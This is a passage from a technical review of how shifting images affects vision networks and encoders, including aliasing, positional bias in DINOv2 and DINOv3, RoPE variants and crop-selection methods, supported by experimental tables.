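The fully connected ending is enough to explain why AlexNet and the versions of VGG16 failed when trained from scratch at one position, but not why ResNet-50 failed. Biscione and Bowers point to stride as a possible cause, because aliasing can produce a checkerboard pattern. But VGG16 has the same total stride of 32 pixels, and nearly all the test positions were misaligned with its sampling grid too, yet it reached 98% with global average pooling. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found stripes of lower accuracy in a VGG-16 with pooled features, but accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points on handwritten digits in 128-pixel images.

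The cause may be the way ResNet-50 reduces resolution rather than the amount. Alsallakh and colleagues counted the paths by which each pixel can influence the final features. If a three-position kernel moves in steps of 2, every other pixel falls into two windows and the rest into one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls into one, two or four windows, so the counts form a checkerboard. VGG's 2 by 2 pooling windows do not overlap, so every pixel falls into exactly one. When Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged these windows to 3 by 3, the same checkerboard appeared in VGG-19.

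A ResNet trained on items at one alignment with this pattern might therefore compute quite different features for the same items at another. DenseNet-121 also begins with overlapping windows, but it later reduces resolution by averaging 2 by 2 blocks of positions, which may reduce this effect. Neither study tested this explanation by swapping the downsampling layers of two networks.

Gunasekar's ResNet-18 is a partial counterexample. It has similar strided layers, but when trained without augmentation it lost only nine points at its worst position. This may be because its training photographs show parts such as wheels and ears at many alignments, even when the photographs themselves aren't shifted. Biscione and Bowers' small items varied less in this way. ImageNet pretraining also greatly improved ResNet-50 in their test, so varied data can make up for whatever its architecture lacks.

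The effect of batch normalization is also unclear. It slightly helped VGG16 when the network was trained from scratch, but hurt it on four of the five collections after ImageNet pretraining. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that the operation itself is translation equivariant. Batch normalization may still change which weights the fully connected layers learn, or how much fine-tuning alters the pretrained weights.

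## Does learned invariance hold for unusual images and one-pixel shifts?

Azulay and Weiss found that moving a crop by one pixel changed up to 14% of a network's top labels, even though all the networks they tested had trained with random crops. ImageNet training normally uses such crops, which make a network as likely to receive one view of a photograph as the same view moved by a pixel. This should teach it to ignore one-pixel shifts.

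Data augmentation constrains a network only on shifted copies of the training images. Azulay and Weiss therefore expected learned invariance to extend only to images that resemble the training images, and they examined what those images have in common.

### Photographer's bias

Photographs tend to show their subjects centred and at typical sizes, which Azulay and Weiss call photographer's bias. They marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and recorded their positions and spacing. Almost every picture was a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. After a statistical test on all ImageNet categories, they concluded that object positions and sizes in the collection are extremely biased. Bouchacourt and colleagues also found objects concentrated near the centre, but with a wide range of sizes.

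Random crops only partly correct this bias, because they can't make an object much smaller in the frame than it was in the original. A photograph shrunk to 100 pixels and placed in a 224-pixel frame is therefore unlike almost all of the training images.

Azulay and Weiss varied the size of such embedded photographs. When the photograph was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size the networks expected, a one-pixel change in its position or size altered the label about 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, this rose to about 30% for the more modern networks. The photographs were the same at every size, so their content cannot explain the increase. However, shrinking a photograph also removes fine detail and makes one pixel a larger share of its width (1% at 100 pixels, less than 0.5% at 220).

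### Typical and unusual photographs

A second test used no shrinking or black frames. Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each of 1,000 test photographs was of the training set. They took features from the pooling layer of a ResNet-50, compared each photograph's features with those of every training image, and averaged the correlations with the ten most similar images. A close-up of a dog's face scored high, while a dog photographed from a distance among other objects scored low.

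When the crop moved by one pixel, the networks almost never changed their label for the most typical photographs, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. This happened even though every test image was cropped the same way as the training images. Three different networks had similar failure rates, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the networks' shared training set. Zhang's blurred networks followed the same pattern, changing their label for up to 20% of the least typical photographs.

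Unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and a network that scores two labels almost equally may switch between them after any small change. To check this explanation, Azulay and Weiss used the network's confidence instead of the photograph's typicality to predict label changes. Lower confidence was associated with more label changes, but the link was weaker than with typicality. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although a correlation cannot rule that out.

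### Augmentation outside its own range

If the problem is a lack of variety, more augmentation might solve it. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* proposed training networks on shrunken, shifted pictures in black frames as well as on ordinary crops, and found that this made them more invariant to such changes. Azulay and Weiss tested how far the benefit extends by training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with pictures shrunk and shifted on a black background, and with pictures enlarged and cropped. They measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for pictures of many sizes.

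Each kind of augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes it had covered. Azulay and Weiss found no evidence that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts. Their network without stride never changed its label in a similar test.

This seems to conflict with Gunasekar's finding that convolutional networks trained on four-pixel shifts stay accurate at eight pixels. But Gunasekar kept the picture and frame the same size when testing larger shifts, while Azulay and Weiss changed the size of the pictures. A convolutional network can reuse its detectors when a picture moves but needs different ones when the picture changes size.

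A network without convolution can fail even when the shift is only somewhat larger. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* tests a small network that begins with one fully connected layer. Each image is 28 pixels wide and shows a blue digit on a random black-and-white checkerboard. The network trains on cyclic shifts of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 pixels. The table gives accuracy for vertical shifts.

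| Network | No shift | −4 pixels | −6 pixels | −8 pixels | −10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 78.5% | 45.1% | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| With a fixed operator | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| With a learned operator | 91.9% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The ordinary network lost almost half its accuracy two pixels outside the trained range. The dataset leaves out the digit 9, so guessing among the nine remaining classes would give 11% accuracy.

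The other two networks include a latent operator, a matrix φ that does to the features what a one-step shift does to the picture. If a digit moves by k steps, the network multiplies its features by φ⁻ᵏ to bring them back to a standard position before classifying them. Training penalises any difference between the results for two shifted copies of the same digit. At test time the shift is unknown, so the network tries every possible k and keeps the features closest to a stored set of 2,000 examples. The method can undo shifts larger than any in training because a larger shift only requires applying φ⁻¹ more times.

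The fixed operator cyclically shifts the features, so the symmetry is built in. The learned operator starts as a random matrix, and its only hint is a penalty that pushes φ⁷⁰ towards the identity, meaning that 70 steps should lead back to the start. A full circle takes 14 steps of two pixels, and 70 is a multiple of 14, so the true operator satisfies the penalty exactly. The penalty therefore suits this task, although the study presents it as a weak assumption that needs no tailoring. Even with this penalty, accuracy with the learned operator fell to 72% at the largest horizontal shift. The method has not yet worked on large or complex datasets outside the trained range.

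### Encoders trained on very large collections

Azulay and Weiss's networks learned from about a million photographs. Gunasekar suggested that robustness might come from the size of an extremely large dataset. Shifman and Weiss tested this idea in 2024 on two encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. OpenCLIP had learned to match pictures with captions from two billion pairs, and DINOv2 had learned from a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. For comparison, Shifman and Weiss included convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and the alias-free convolutional network.

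Shifman and Weiss tested crop shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by moving a 224-pixel window within each 256-pixel picture. They selected only photographs whose main object stays inside the window at every window position. The table gives results for one-pixel shifts. Its last two columns concern the picture retrieved using the features from 1,300 others of the same class.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, label | Worst case, label | Consistency, retrieved image | Worst case, retrieved image |
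|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 96.10% | 89.79% | 83.09% | 59.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 97.92% | 94.35% | 86.33% | 65.58% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 81.98% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |
| Alias-free network | 74.91% | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.46% | 89.77% |

OpenCLIP's accuracy cannot be compared with the other models' accuracy, because Shifman and Weiss classified its features by nearest neighbours instead of training a classifier on them.

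DINOv2's label consistency was 97.60%, but a random one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture about 15% of the time (84.77% consistency). For about 38% of the photographs, at least one of the eight possible one-pixel shifts changed the retrieved picture (62.42% worst-case robustness). The abstract's statement that a one-pixel shift changes the representation for about 40% of images refers to this worst case.

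The failures are concentrated in a minority of the photographs. If each of the eight shifts had an independent 15% chance of changing the retrieved picture, 73% of the photographs would be affected, but only 38% are. The other 62% are stable under all eight shifts, while an affected photograph changes under about three of them on average.

A different retrieved picture can still be a good match. For one photograph of a baby holding a lens cap, DINOv2 retrieved four different pictures as the window moved, and all of them resembled the original. But the alias-free network, searching the same 1,300 candidates, retrieved the same picture 96.46% of the time, so the presence of many similar candidates does not make such instability inevitable.

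ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was at least as consistent as DINOv2 on every measure, so large training sets did not give the encoders an advantage over it. Large-scale training may still have helped transformers. An ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet retrieved the same picture after the shift only 71.02% of the time, compared with 84.77% for DINOv2, although the two models differ in more than their data. DINOv2's output rose and fell at regular intervals as the window moved, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to its patch grid.

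Larger shifts caused more failures. At nine pixels, DINOv2's label consistency was 95.87%, but its worst-case retrieval score dropped to 26.91%, and the alias-free network's dropped to 55.01%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, DINOv2's labels were less stable than on ordinary ImageNet, which agrees with Azulay and Weiss's results on unusual images.

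### Why cyclic guarantees do not cover crop shifts

The proofs for polyphase and alias-free networks assume that a shift brings in no new pixels. Shifting a crop sideways by one pixel replaces a column of pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is less than half a percent of the pixels, but it can still affect features far from the edge.

A window covers eight of the nine values in the row (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5). It first holds (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). With positions numbered from zero, the even ones hold (0, 1, 0, 0) and the odd ones hold (0, 3, 0, 0), so adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the odd ones, which have the larger norm. When the window moves one place to the right, it holds (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5), with (0, 3, 0, 0) in the even positions and (1, 0, 0, 5) in the odd ones. Without the 5, the layer would switch to the even positions and its output would stay the same. Because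 the 5 gives the odd positions the larger norm, the layer keeps them, and the object (1, 3) now contributes a 1 instead of a 3.

Alias-free networks do not choose between grids, but they treat opposite edges of the image as neighbours, so a new column on the right changes features on both sides. Filters that remove high frequencies spread the change further. In one of Shifman and Weiss's examples, the alias-free network retrieved the same picture after a cyclic one-pixel shift but a very different one after a crop shift. It was still the most robust unmodified network in their one-pixel tests, so protection against cyclic shifts partly carries over to other shifts.

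### Inference by crop selection

Shifman and Weiss's own method can give a guarantee for crop shifts too. It passes only the highest-scoring crop of an image to an unchanged network, after discarding crops at the edge of the range and crops that score lower than at least one of their eight neighbours.

One version of the score multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions that differ from their surroundings. This version starts with a wide filter and switches to narrower ones if no crop stands out.

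If the same crop wins before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels and must give an identical answer. An image of n by n pixels contains (n − k + 1)² crops of k by k pixels. Shifts of up to Δ pixels in each direction bring new crops into view, for a total of (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)², but only (n − k + 1 − 2Δ)² of them are present after every shift. If the best crop in the total belongs to this shared group, it wins every time. Assuming that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, worst-case robustness is at least

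((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The experiments used n = 224 and k = 140, which gives a bound of (83/87)², or 91%, for one-pixel shifts and 42% for nine-pixel shifts. The bound holds for any network, and actual results should be better because a good network often gives the same answer for two different crops.

The next table compares each network with and without crop selection, using the Mexican hat filter. The robustness figures are worst cases for the retrieved image.

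| Network | Accuracy | Robustness, one pixel | Robustness, nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11% → 82.43% | 62.42% → 95.14% | 26.91% → 63.08% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% → 78.93% | 65.58% → 94.98% | 29.13% → 61.04% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% → 72.87% | 59.16% → 94.30% | 21.20% → 58.12% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% → 65.75% | 57.01% → 94.63% | 22.22% → 59.09% |

The random pattern did about as well as the Mexican hat. The method requires little computation, but it discards 61% of the image area, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy by less than two points and that of the ConvNeXt networks by about five. Larger crops preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee. Selecting 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image should lose no accuracy compared with normal practice, but according to the formula it would guarantee only 78% robustness to one-pixel shifts.

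Cyclic shifts involve no such trade-off between crop size and the guarantee, because all the crops that wrap around the edge are still present after any shift. On the full ImageNet test, DINOv2 was 83.93% accurate with the cyclic version and 84.1% accurate without it.

Crop selection protects against camera movements, which shift the whole scene. If an object moves against its background, the contents of the crops change and the guarantee no longer applies. The method also can't make a network recognise an object in a position where it would otherwise fail.

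### Newer encoders and multimodal models

More recent models still depend on how an image lines up with their patches. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks that need an output for every pixel or point. The paper's method runs the model four times, with the patch grid shifted by zero or half a patch in each direction, then realigns the outputs and averages them. If the model were perfectly equivariant, the four realigned outputs would match and averaging them would not improve the result.

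Averaging improved every main result, but only modestly. On ADE20K, a set of scenes with every pixel labeled, the overlap score between predicted and true regions rose from 48.82 to 49.58 with DINOv3 and from 43.77 to 45.16 with DINOv2. Accuracy at matching points between two pictures of the same scene rose by 0.96 points with DINOv3 and 3.75 with DINOv2. DINOv3's smaller gains suggest that the newer encoder depends less on the grid. Averaging takes about four times as long, and part of its benefit may come from combining several predictions of any kind. In a test on street scenes, averaging over four ordinary shifts produced up to half the gain, though those shifts also move the image relative to the grid.

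Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, usually pass the features from an image encoder to a language model. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) cyclically shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. A single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. In one example, the smaller open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified two monarch butterflies in a picture, but answered "no" when the picture moved by two pixels.

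The effect of shifts also depends on the type of question. Shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 31% of pictures with counting questions, but for only 14% with questions about the whole scene. Counting depends on details that a different patch grid can split or merge, whereas most patches in a beach scene are evidence for the same answer. The strip of pixels that reappears at the opposite edge could also affect a count.

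Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, repeated such tests with newer open models. Small cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and changed the answer at least once for 16.8% of pictures, almost the same as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some answers changed even though the shifts moved the model's internal features, on average, only 4% as far as the distance between two unrelated pictures.

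Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust. In Qwen3-VL, the share of pictures for which at least one alteration changed the answer rose from 37.6% with 2 billion weights to 47.6% with 4 billion. In Gemma-3, it rose from 47.1% with 4 billion weights to 67.1% with 12 billion. But these figures are weak evidence about shifts alone, because they also include rotations, changes of scale and misleading text written on the picture, and the text caused far more changes than the shifts did. Larger image classifiers do seem to be more robust to shifts. In Michaeli and Soudry's experiments, the smallest ordinary XCiT kept its label under 83.7% of random cyclic shifts, and the next larger version did so under 91.4%.

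### Stable averages and unstable answers

These failures can be common and still barely affect average accuracy, because shifts also correct some wrong answers. In one sample of about 3,500 pictures with eight shifts each, Wani and colleagues counted 694 right answers that became wrong and 618 wrong answers that became right. About one answer in 16 changed, including some that went from one wrong answer to another, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%.

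Answers also change more often on questions that are hard for the model. In a test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 79% of all questions and 88% of those for which no alteration of the picture changed its answer, which implies about 56% on the rest. When a model is close to guessing on a question, a shift that changes its answer has little effect on its accuracy.

Results also depend on the test images. Gunasekar's shifted test sets contain the same kinds of photographs as the training set, at the same size and in the same frame, so a network can do well on them with only partial invariance. Azulay and Weiss found most failures among unusual photographs, which make up a small share of such a test and so have little effect on its average.

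Finally, a classifier can learn to ignore features that change when an image shifts. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to label the pixels of photographs, then shifted the test pictures cyclically. Its score for overlap with the true regions fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, even though the features depend on position. The researchers explain that this learning requires enough labelled examples, and they expect position dependence to cause more trouble in fields such as materials science, where labelled images are scarce.

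## Do relative position encodings remove dependence on position?

DINOv2 adds a learned position vector to every patch, so we would expect its features to depend on position. Its successor DINOv3 uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which lets position affect the attention between two patches only through their offset. Vision transformers with RoPE are usually more accurate than those with absolute encodings. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt two views held by many researchers, that equivariance explains this higher accuracy and that the features of RoPE models contain little or no information about a patch's position.

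### Equivariance and accuracy

Van de Geijn and colleagues call the usual reasoning circular. In their view, researchers assume that relative encodings work well because they are relative, then require every new encoding to be relative, so nobody tests the alternative. To test the assumption, the team designed one encoding that resembles RoPE but is not equivariant, and another that is equivariant but lacks RoPE's variety of frequencies.

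The first, Spherical RoPE, splits each query and key into groups of three numbers and treats each group as a point in space. For a patch in column x and row y, it rotates the point about one axis by an angle proportional to y, then about a second axis by an angle proportional to x. If B(y) and A(x) are these rotations, the score for a query q at (x, y) and a key k at (x′, y′) is

(A(x)B(y)q)ᵀ A(x′)B(y′)k = qᵀ B(−y) A(x′ − x) B(y′) k.

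Rotations about different axes do not commute, so the two rows, y and y′, remain separate in the formula. In mixed RoPE the rotations do commute, so B(−y) and B(y′) combine into B(y′ − y) and the score depends only on the offset.

Spherical RoPE keeps equivariance to horizontal shifts but loses it for vertical ones. Its x and y coordinates act like longitude and latitude on a globe. Two points 90 degrees of longitude apart have an inner product of 0 at the equator, 0.75 at a latitude of 60 degrees, and 1 at the pole, where all longitudes meet. Moving both patches up therefore changes their score, while moving both sideways leaves it unchanged because x and x′ appear only as a difference.

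The second encoding, Uniform RoPE, is axial RoPE with a single frequency, at which the rotation makes one full turn across the image. Like axial RoPE, it is equivariant.

Van de Geijn and colleagues trained the same small vision transformer with each encoding, three times per dataset. They used LieRE, which learns rotations of the whole vector, only on CIFAR-100.

| Encoding | Scores depend only on offsets | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
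|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | No | 64.2% | 72.7% |
| Uniform RoPE | Yes | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Axial RoPE, fixed frequencies | Yes | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Spherical RoPE, fixed frequencies | Horizontally | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Axial RoPE, learned frequencies | Yes | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Mixed RoPE, learned frequencies | Yes | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Spherical RoPE, learned frequencies | Horizontally | 74.1% | 77.4% |
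| LieRE | Not guaranteed | 73.1% | – |

Spherical RoPE is not strictly equivariant, yet it beat axial RoPE and matched mixed RoPE on ImageNet, which suggests that strict equivariance does not explain RoPE's accuracy. Spherical and mixed RoPE can both express diagonal attention patterns, which axial RoPE cannot, so this ability seems to matter more than equivariance. A variety of frequencies also helps, since Uniform RoPE did worse than the other rotary encodings.

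Uniform RoPE still beat the absolute encoding by 2.2 points on ImageNet, so neither diagonals nor varied frequencies explain the whole advantage. Horizontal equivariance could explain part of Spherical RoPE's lead over the absolute encoding. But LieRE, which guarantees equivariance in neither direction, beat the absolute encoding by 8.9 points on CIFAR-100. Van de Geijn and colleagues speculate that the absolute encoding does worse because it adds position vectors to the patch vectors, so the same numbers have to represent both content and position.

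Equivariance showed no clear advantage when training data was scarce either. In single runs trained on a fifth of CIFAR-100, learned Spherical RoPE reached 57.2% accuracy, mixed RoPE 56.9% and the absolute encoding 45.9%. Spherical and mixed RoPE also tied on a segmentation task.

In *Where to Attend*, Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion, based on eight datasets of images, videos and three-dimensional scans. They call translation invariance "often crucial" because the only encoding they tested without it, an absolute encoding made of sines and cosines, usually did badly. At detecting objects in COCO, a large photo collection, this encoding scored 34.7 and axial RoPE scored 38.8. But ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance and is also translation invariant, scored only 33.9, so translation invariance alone does not explain RoPE's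 lead. On scans of indoor scenes, the absolute encoding came first, perhaps because height above the floor helps to identify a table.

### What the accuracy comparison leaves open

Van de Geijn and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy on centre crops of ordinary photographs and did not test shifted objects. An encoding could do well on these crops even if it failed for objects near the edge.

All the networks compared also have other features that prevent equivariance, including the patch grid and attention across the whole frame, so none would be equivariant with any of these encodings. Because the comparison varies the encoding alone, it could miss a benefit that appears only when the other components are equivariant too.

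Training can also weaken an encoding's dependence on position. Many of the learned frequencies ended up near zero, especially in later layers, and a rotation with zero frequency does not depend on position. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) notes that a model can "unlearn" RoPE by setting its angles to zero. A network with learned Spherical RoPE may therefore be closer to equivariance than its formula suggests. However, Spherical RoPE also beat axial RoPE when the frequencies were fixed, and learned near-zero frequencies cannot explain that result.

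The experiments support the conclusion that RoPE does not need strict equivariance to be accurate on ordinary photographs. Van de Geijn and colleagues go further in the abstract of their conference version and write that relative encodings matter less than people believe. That claim has not been tested on shifted objects.

### Reading a patch's position from its features

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested directly whether features contain absolute position. They ran images through a trained model and fitted a linear regression, called a probe, that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its features. They fitted each probe on about 2.5% of an image's patches and tested it on the others. The score is

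R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average position).

A score of 1 means the probe is perfect, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. In ordinary photographs, a probe could succeed by recognising sky at the top. The main test therefore used 100 microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which look much the same in every part of the image. A second test used random noise.

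| Model | Position encoding | Trained with labels or captions | R², microscope images | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | Learned absolute | Yes | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| EVA02 | RoPE | Yes | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| CLIP | Learned absolute | Yes | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| DeiT | Learned absolute | Yes | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| SAM | Learned absolute | Yes | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned absolute | No | 0.79 | 0.70 |
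| DINOv2, small | Learned absolute | No | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small | RoPE | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The two models with RoPE are near opposite ends of the table, so the type of encoding does not determine how much positional information the features contain. The type of training is a better predictor. Models trained on images alone have strong positional bias, while most of those trained on labels or captions have little. SAM, which outlines objects, is an exception, but it started from a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

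For DINOv2, a position probe fitted on one microscope image scored 0.80 on that image and 0.59 on another. The model thus encodes position in a similar way in different images.

Individual features also become less positional with depth in DINOv2 but more positional in DINOv3. A probe that uses all of DINOv2's features together still does about equally well at every layer. Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to DINOv2 adding its position vectors once, at the start, whereas DINOv3 applies RoPE in every layer. Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRASOR*, saw the same trend in DINOv3 when they compared patches at the edge and the centre of 45 microscope images with all the others. Their automated microscope therefore uses features from the fifth of twelve layers.

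In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found this positional bias while matching objects between photographs. DINOv3's features from the left side of one picture tended to match features from the left side of an unrelated picture, mostly in plain background areas. The researchers saw much less of this in DINOv2.

### How absolute position returns

A RoPE score depends on position only through the offset between two patches, but the available offsets depend on where a patch lies. For example, a patch at the left edge has no neighbour on its left. In many transformers, patches can also attend to a class token, an extra vector that collects information for classifying the whole image.

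Suppose each patch divides its attention equally among itself, its left and right neighbours and the class token. A patch in the middle of a row gives the class token a quarter of its attention, but a patch at the end of the row has only one neighbour, so it gives the class token a third. If the class token has the value 1 and all patches have the value 0, the outputs for these two patches are 0.25 and 0.33, even in a blank image. Later layers can carry this difference inwards, as happens with zero padding in convolutional networks.

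The class token can reveal position in a second way under RoPE. It always has position zero, so RoPE never rotates it, and a patch's offset from it is the patch's absolute position. Suppose RoPE rotates a patch's query of (1, 0) by 20 degrees per step, and the class token's key is a unit vector at 60 degrees. The score is 1 for a patch at position 3 and 0.5 for patches at positions 0 and 6. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) proves that a suitable key can single out any position this way.

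*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) examined both routes in four models with RoPE. At the fourth block of layers, probes identified the row or column of patches at the edge 95% to 100% of the time, but only 14% to 56% of the time at the centre. The study also blocked attention from the patches to the class token and to DINOv3's four registers, which are also unrotated. It concludes that the border is the main source of information about absolute position and that these tokens contribute too, mostly in early layers. The evidence about the border is less direct than the blocking experiment, because probes would also identify the edges most easily if they were reading a signal that changed smoothly across the image.

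The type of encoding still affects what a network can learn. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed random input into a map of coordinates. It succeeded with absolute encodings and with RoPE, but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding. They suggest that RoPE's slowest rotations may carry position over long distances. ALiBi likely failed in part because it uses only distances, which cannot distinguish the left edge from the right.

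These routes explain how DINOv3 can represent position, but not why it does so when EVA02, which also uses RoPE, barely does. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that keeps similarities between patch features stable and may also reinforce those that come from position. Testing this would require retraining DINOv3 without Gram anchoring. Gram anchoring could at most explain why the bias is stronger in DINOv3, since DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder are biased without it. Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why training without labels preserves so much positional information.

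### Replacing the encoding

Pawlowsky and colleagues removed most of the bias by giving trained models a new encoding. They set DINOv2's position vectors to zero, added ALiBi penalties to every attention layer, and trained the model to reproduce the original DINOv2's features. Distances wrapped around the image's edges, so every patch had the same set of distances to the others.

The new model was trained on the original features, which are biased by position, but it learned mainly their non-positional content because it has no easy way to express position. The four most positional features of the target were also set to zero. That step was not enough by itself, because a model with an absolute encoding relearned the bias under the same training.

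The probe's score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3 after the same treatment. A negative score means the probe did worse on new patches than guessing the average position. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from ALiBi and how much from removing the borders.

The change made little difference on natural photographs. A linear classifier that labels every pixel had an overlap score on Pascal VOC 2012 of 0.762 with DINOv2 and 0.769 with the ALiBi version. The ALiBi version's score stayed at 0.769 under cyclic shifts.

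The benefit was much larger for microscope images with few labels. The task was to separate the components of a nickel alloy, using five training images and 17 test images. A classifier learned from short computer-generated strokes that marked examples of each component, using the model's features and standard image filters. With few strokes, the overlap score was 0.29 with DINOv2's features and 0.57 with the ALiBi version's. With more strokes, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.75.

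With few strokes, a classifier can learn to identify a component partly by its location, as networks did with letters shown in only one part of a canvas. More strokes in more places make position a less reliable clue, which is consistent with the shrinking gap.

Removing the encoding altogether also eliminated the bias, but the model then confused patches that look alike, such as a cat's white shoulder and a white background. ALiBi largely avoids this because it still encodes which patches are close together. However, it uses more memory (765 megabytes instead of 240 for a 1,500-pixel square image) and loses position even where it is informative, as in layered materials.

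### Subtracting position from the features

Cuttano and colleagues correct DINOv3's features without any training. They run a picture of random noise through the model. Since noise has no meaningful content, any regular pattern in its features should come mostly from position. They find the 500 directions that account for most of the variation in these features and put them in the columns of a matrix B. For any other picture with features F, they then use

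F(I − BBᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each feature vector that lies along those directions.

They tested the correction on SPair-71k, where a program receives a point in one photograph, such as the tip of a dog's ear, and has to find the corresponding point in another. A match counts as correct if it falls within a set distance of the true point. The base-size DINOv3's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 50.0% at one distance and from 59.8% to 66.4% at twice that distance. The small and large versions gained 0.9 to 2.8 points, and DINOv2 gained only 0.3.

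DINOv2's small gain is compatible with its high probe score. A probe can decode position from weak traces while disregarding the rest of the features, whereas matching compares whole feature vectors. Position can therefore be easy to read from DINOv2's features and still have little effect on which patches match.

The correction also improved segmentation from a single example, raising the overlap score on COCO from 54.5 to 57.6. Cuttano and colleagues use the corrected features only to compare different pictures. They keep the original features for grouping patches within one picture, because position helps there.

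### Larger images are a different test

Researchers often test position encodings on images larger than those in training. In such a test by van de Geijn and colleagues, Spherical RoPE did best, and they suggest that diagonal patterns may help. Øhrstrøm and colleagues designed an encoding that does especially well on this test. Their Parabolic Position Encoding (PaPE) gives a query at patch i and a key at patch j the score

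qᵢ·kⱼ + Σₗ (aₗ Δₗ² + bₗ Δₗ),

where each Δₗ is a learned mixture of the horizontal and vertical offsets. The network computes aₗ and bₗ from the content of patch i. Since aₗ is always negative, the squared term penalises distance, while the other term favours a direction.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks trained on 224-pixel images. LookHere is a version of ALiBi in which each attention head attends only in a limited range of directions. For the last column, the researchers compressed the positions of the larger image into the range used in training.

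| Encoding | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 pixels, compressed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, sines and cosines | 79.9% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 56.0% |
| Mixed RoPE | 80.0% | 73.6% | 17.1% | 42.9% |
| Axial RoPE | 80.3% | 78.2% | 42.3% | 59.8% |
| ALiBi | 80.0% | 75.3% | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| LookHere | 80.5% | 79.7% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| PaPE | 80.6% | 81.3% | 74.9% | 54.8% |

Every encoding except the first is relative, yet the accuracy of networks using the relative encodings ranges from 17.1% to 74.9% at 1,024 pixels. So a relative encoding does not ensure that a network can handle larger images. Axial RoPE also did better than mixed RoPE at every larger size when positions were not compressed, which counts against the suggestion about diagonals.

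Enlarging an image makes an object span more patches but keeps it in the same part of the picture, whereas shifting the object moves it without changing its size or the offsets between its parts. An image has 14 by 14 patches at 224 pixels and 64 by 64 at 1,024 pixels. At the larger size, an object that was eight patches wide becomes about 37 patches wide, and a network trained on offsets of at most 13 patches has to handle offsets of up to 63.

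The features of the ALiBi version of DINOv2 contain almost no linearly readable position. But when Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a picture of a dog to 1,246 pixels, more than twice the largest training size, the features followed local colour and texture instead of the parts of the dog. DINOv2 and DINOv3, despite their positional bias, gave similar features to patches of the same part.

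## Does robustness to shifted objects extend to other distribution shifts?

A translation guarantee does not cover changes such as enlargement, grain, fog or tilt, or a switch from photographs to cartoons. Researchers call any such difference between training and test images a distribution shift. Here "shift" means a change in the kind of image, not a movement.

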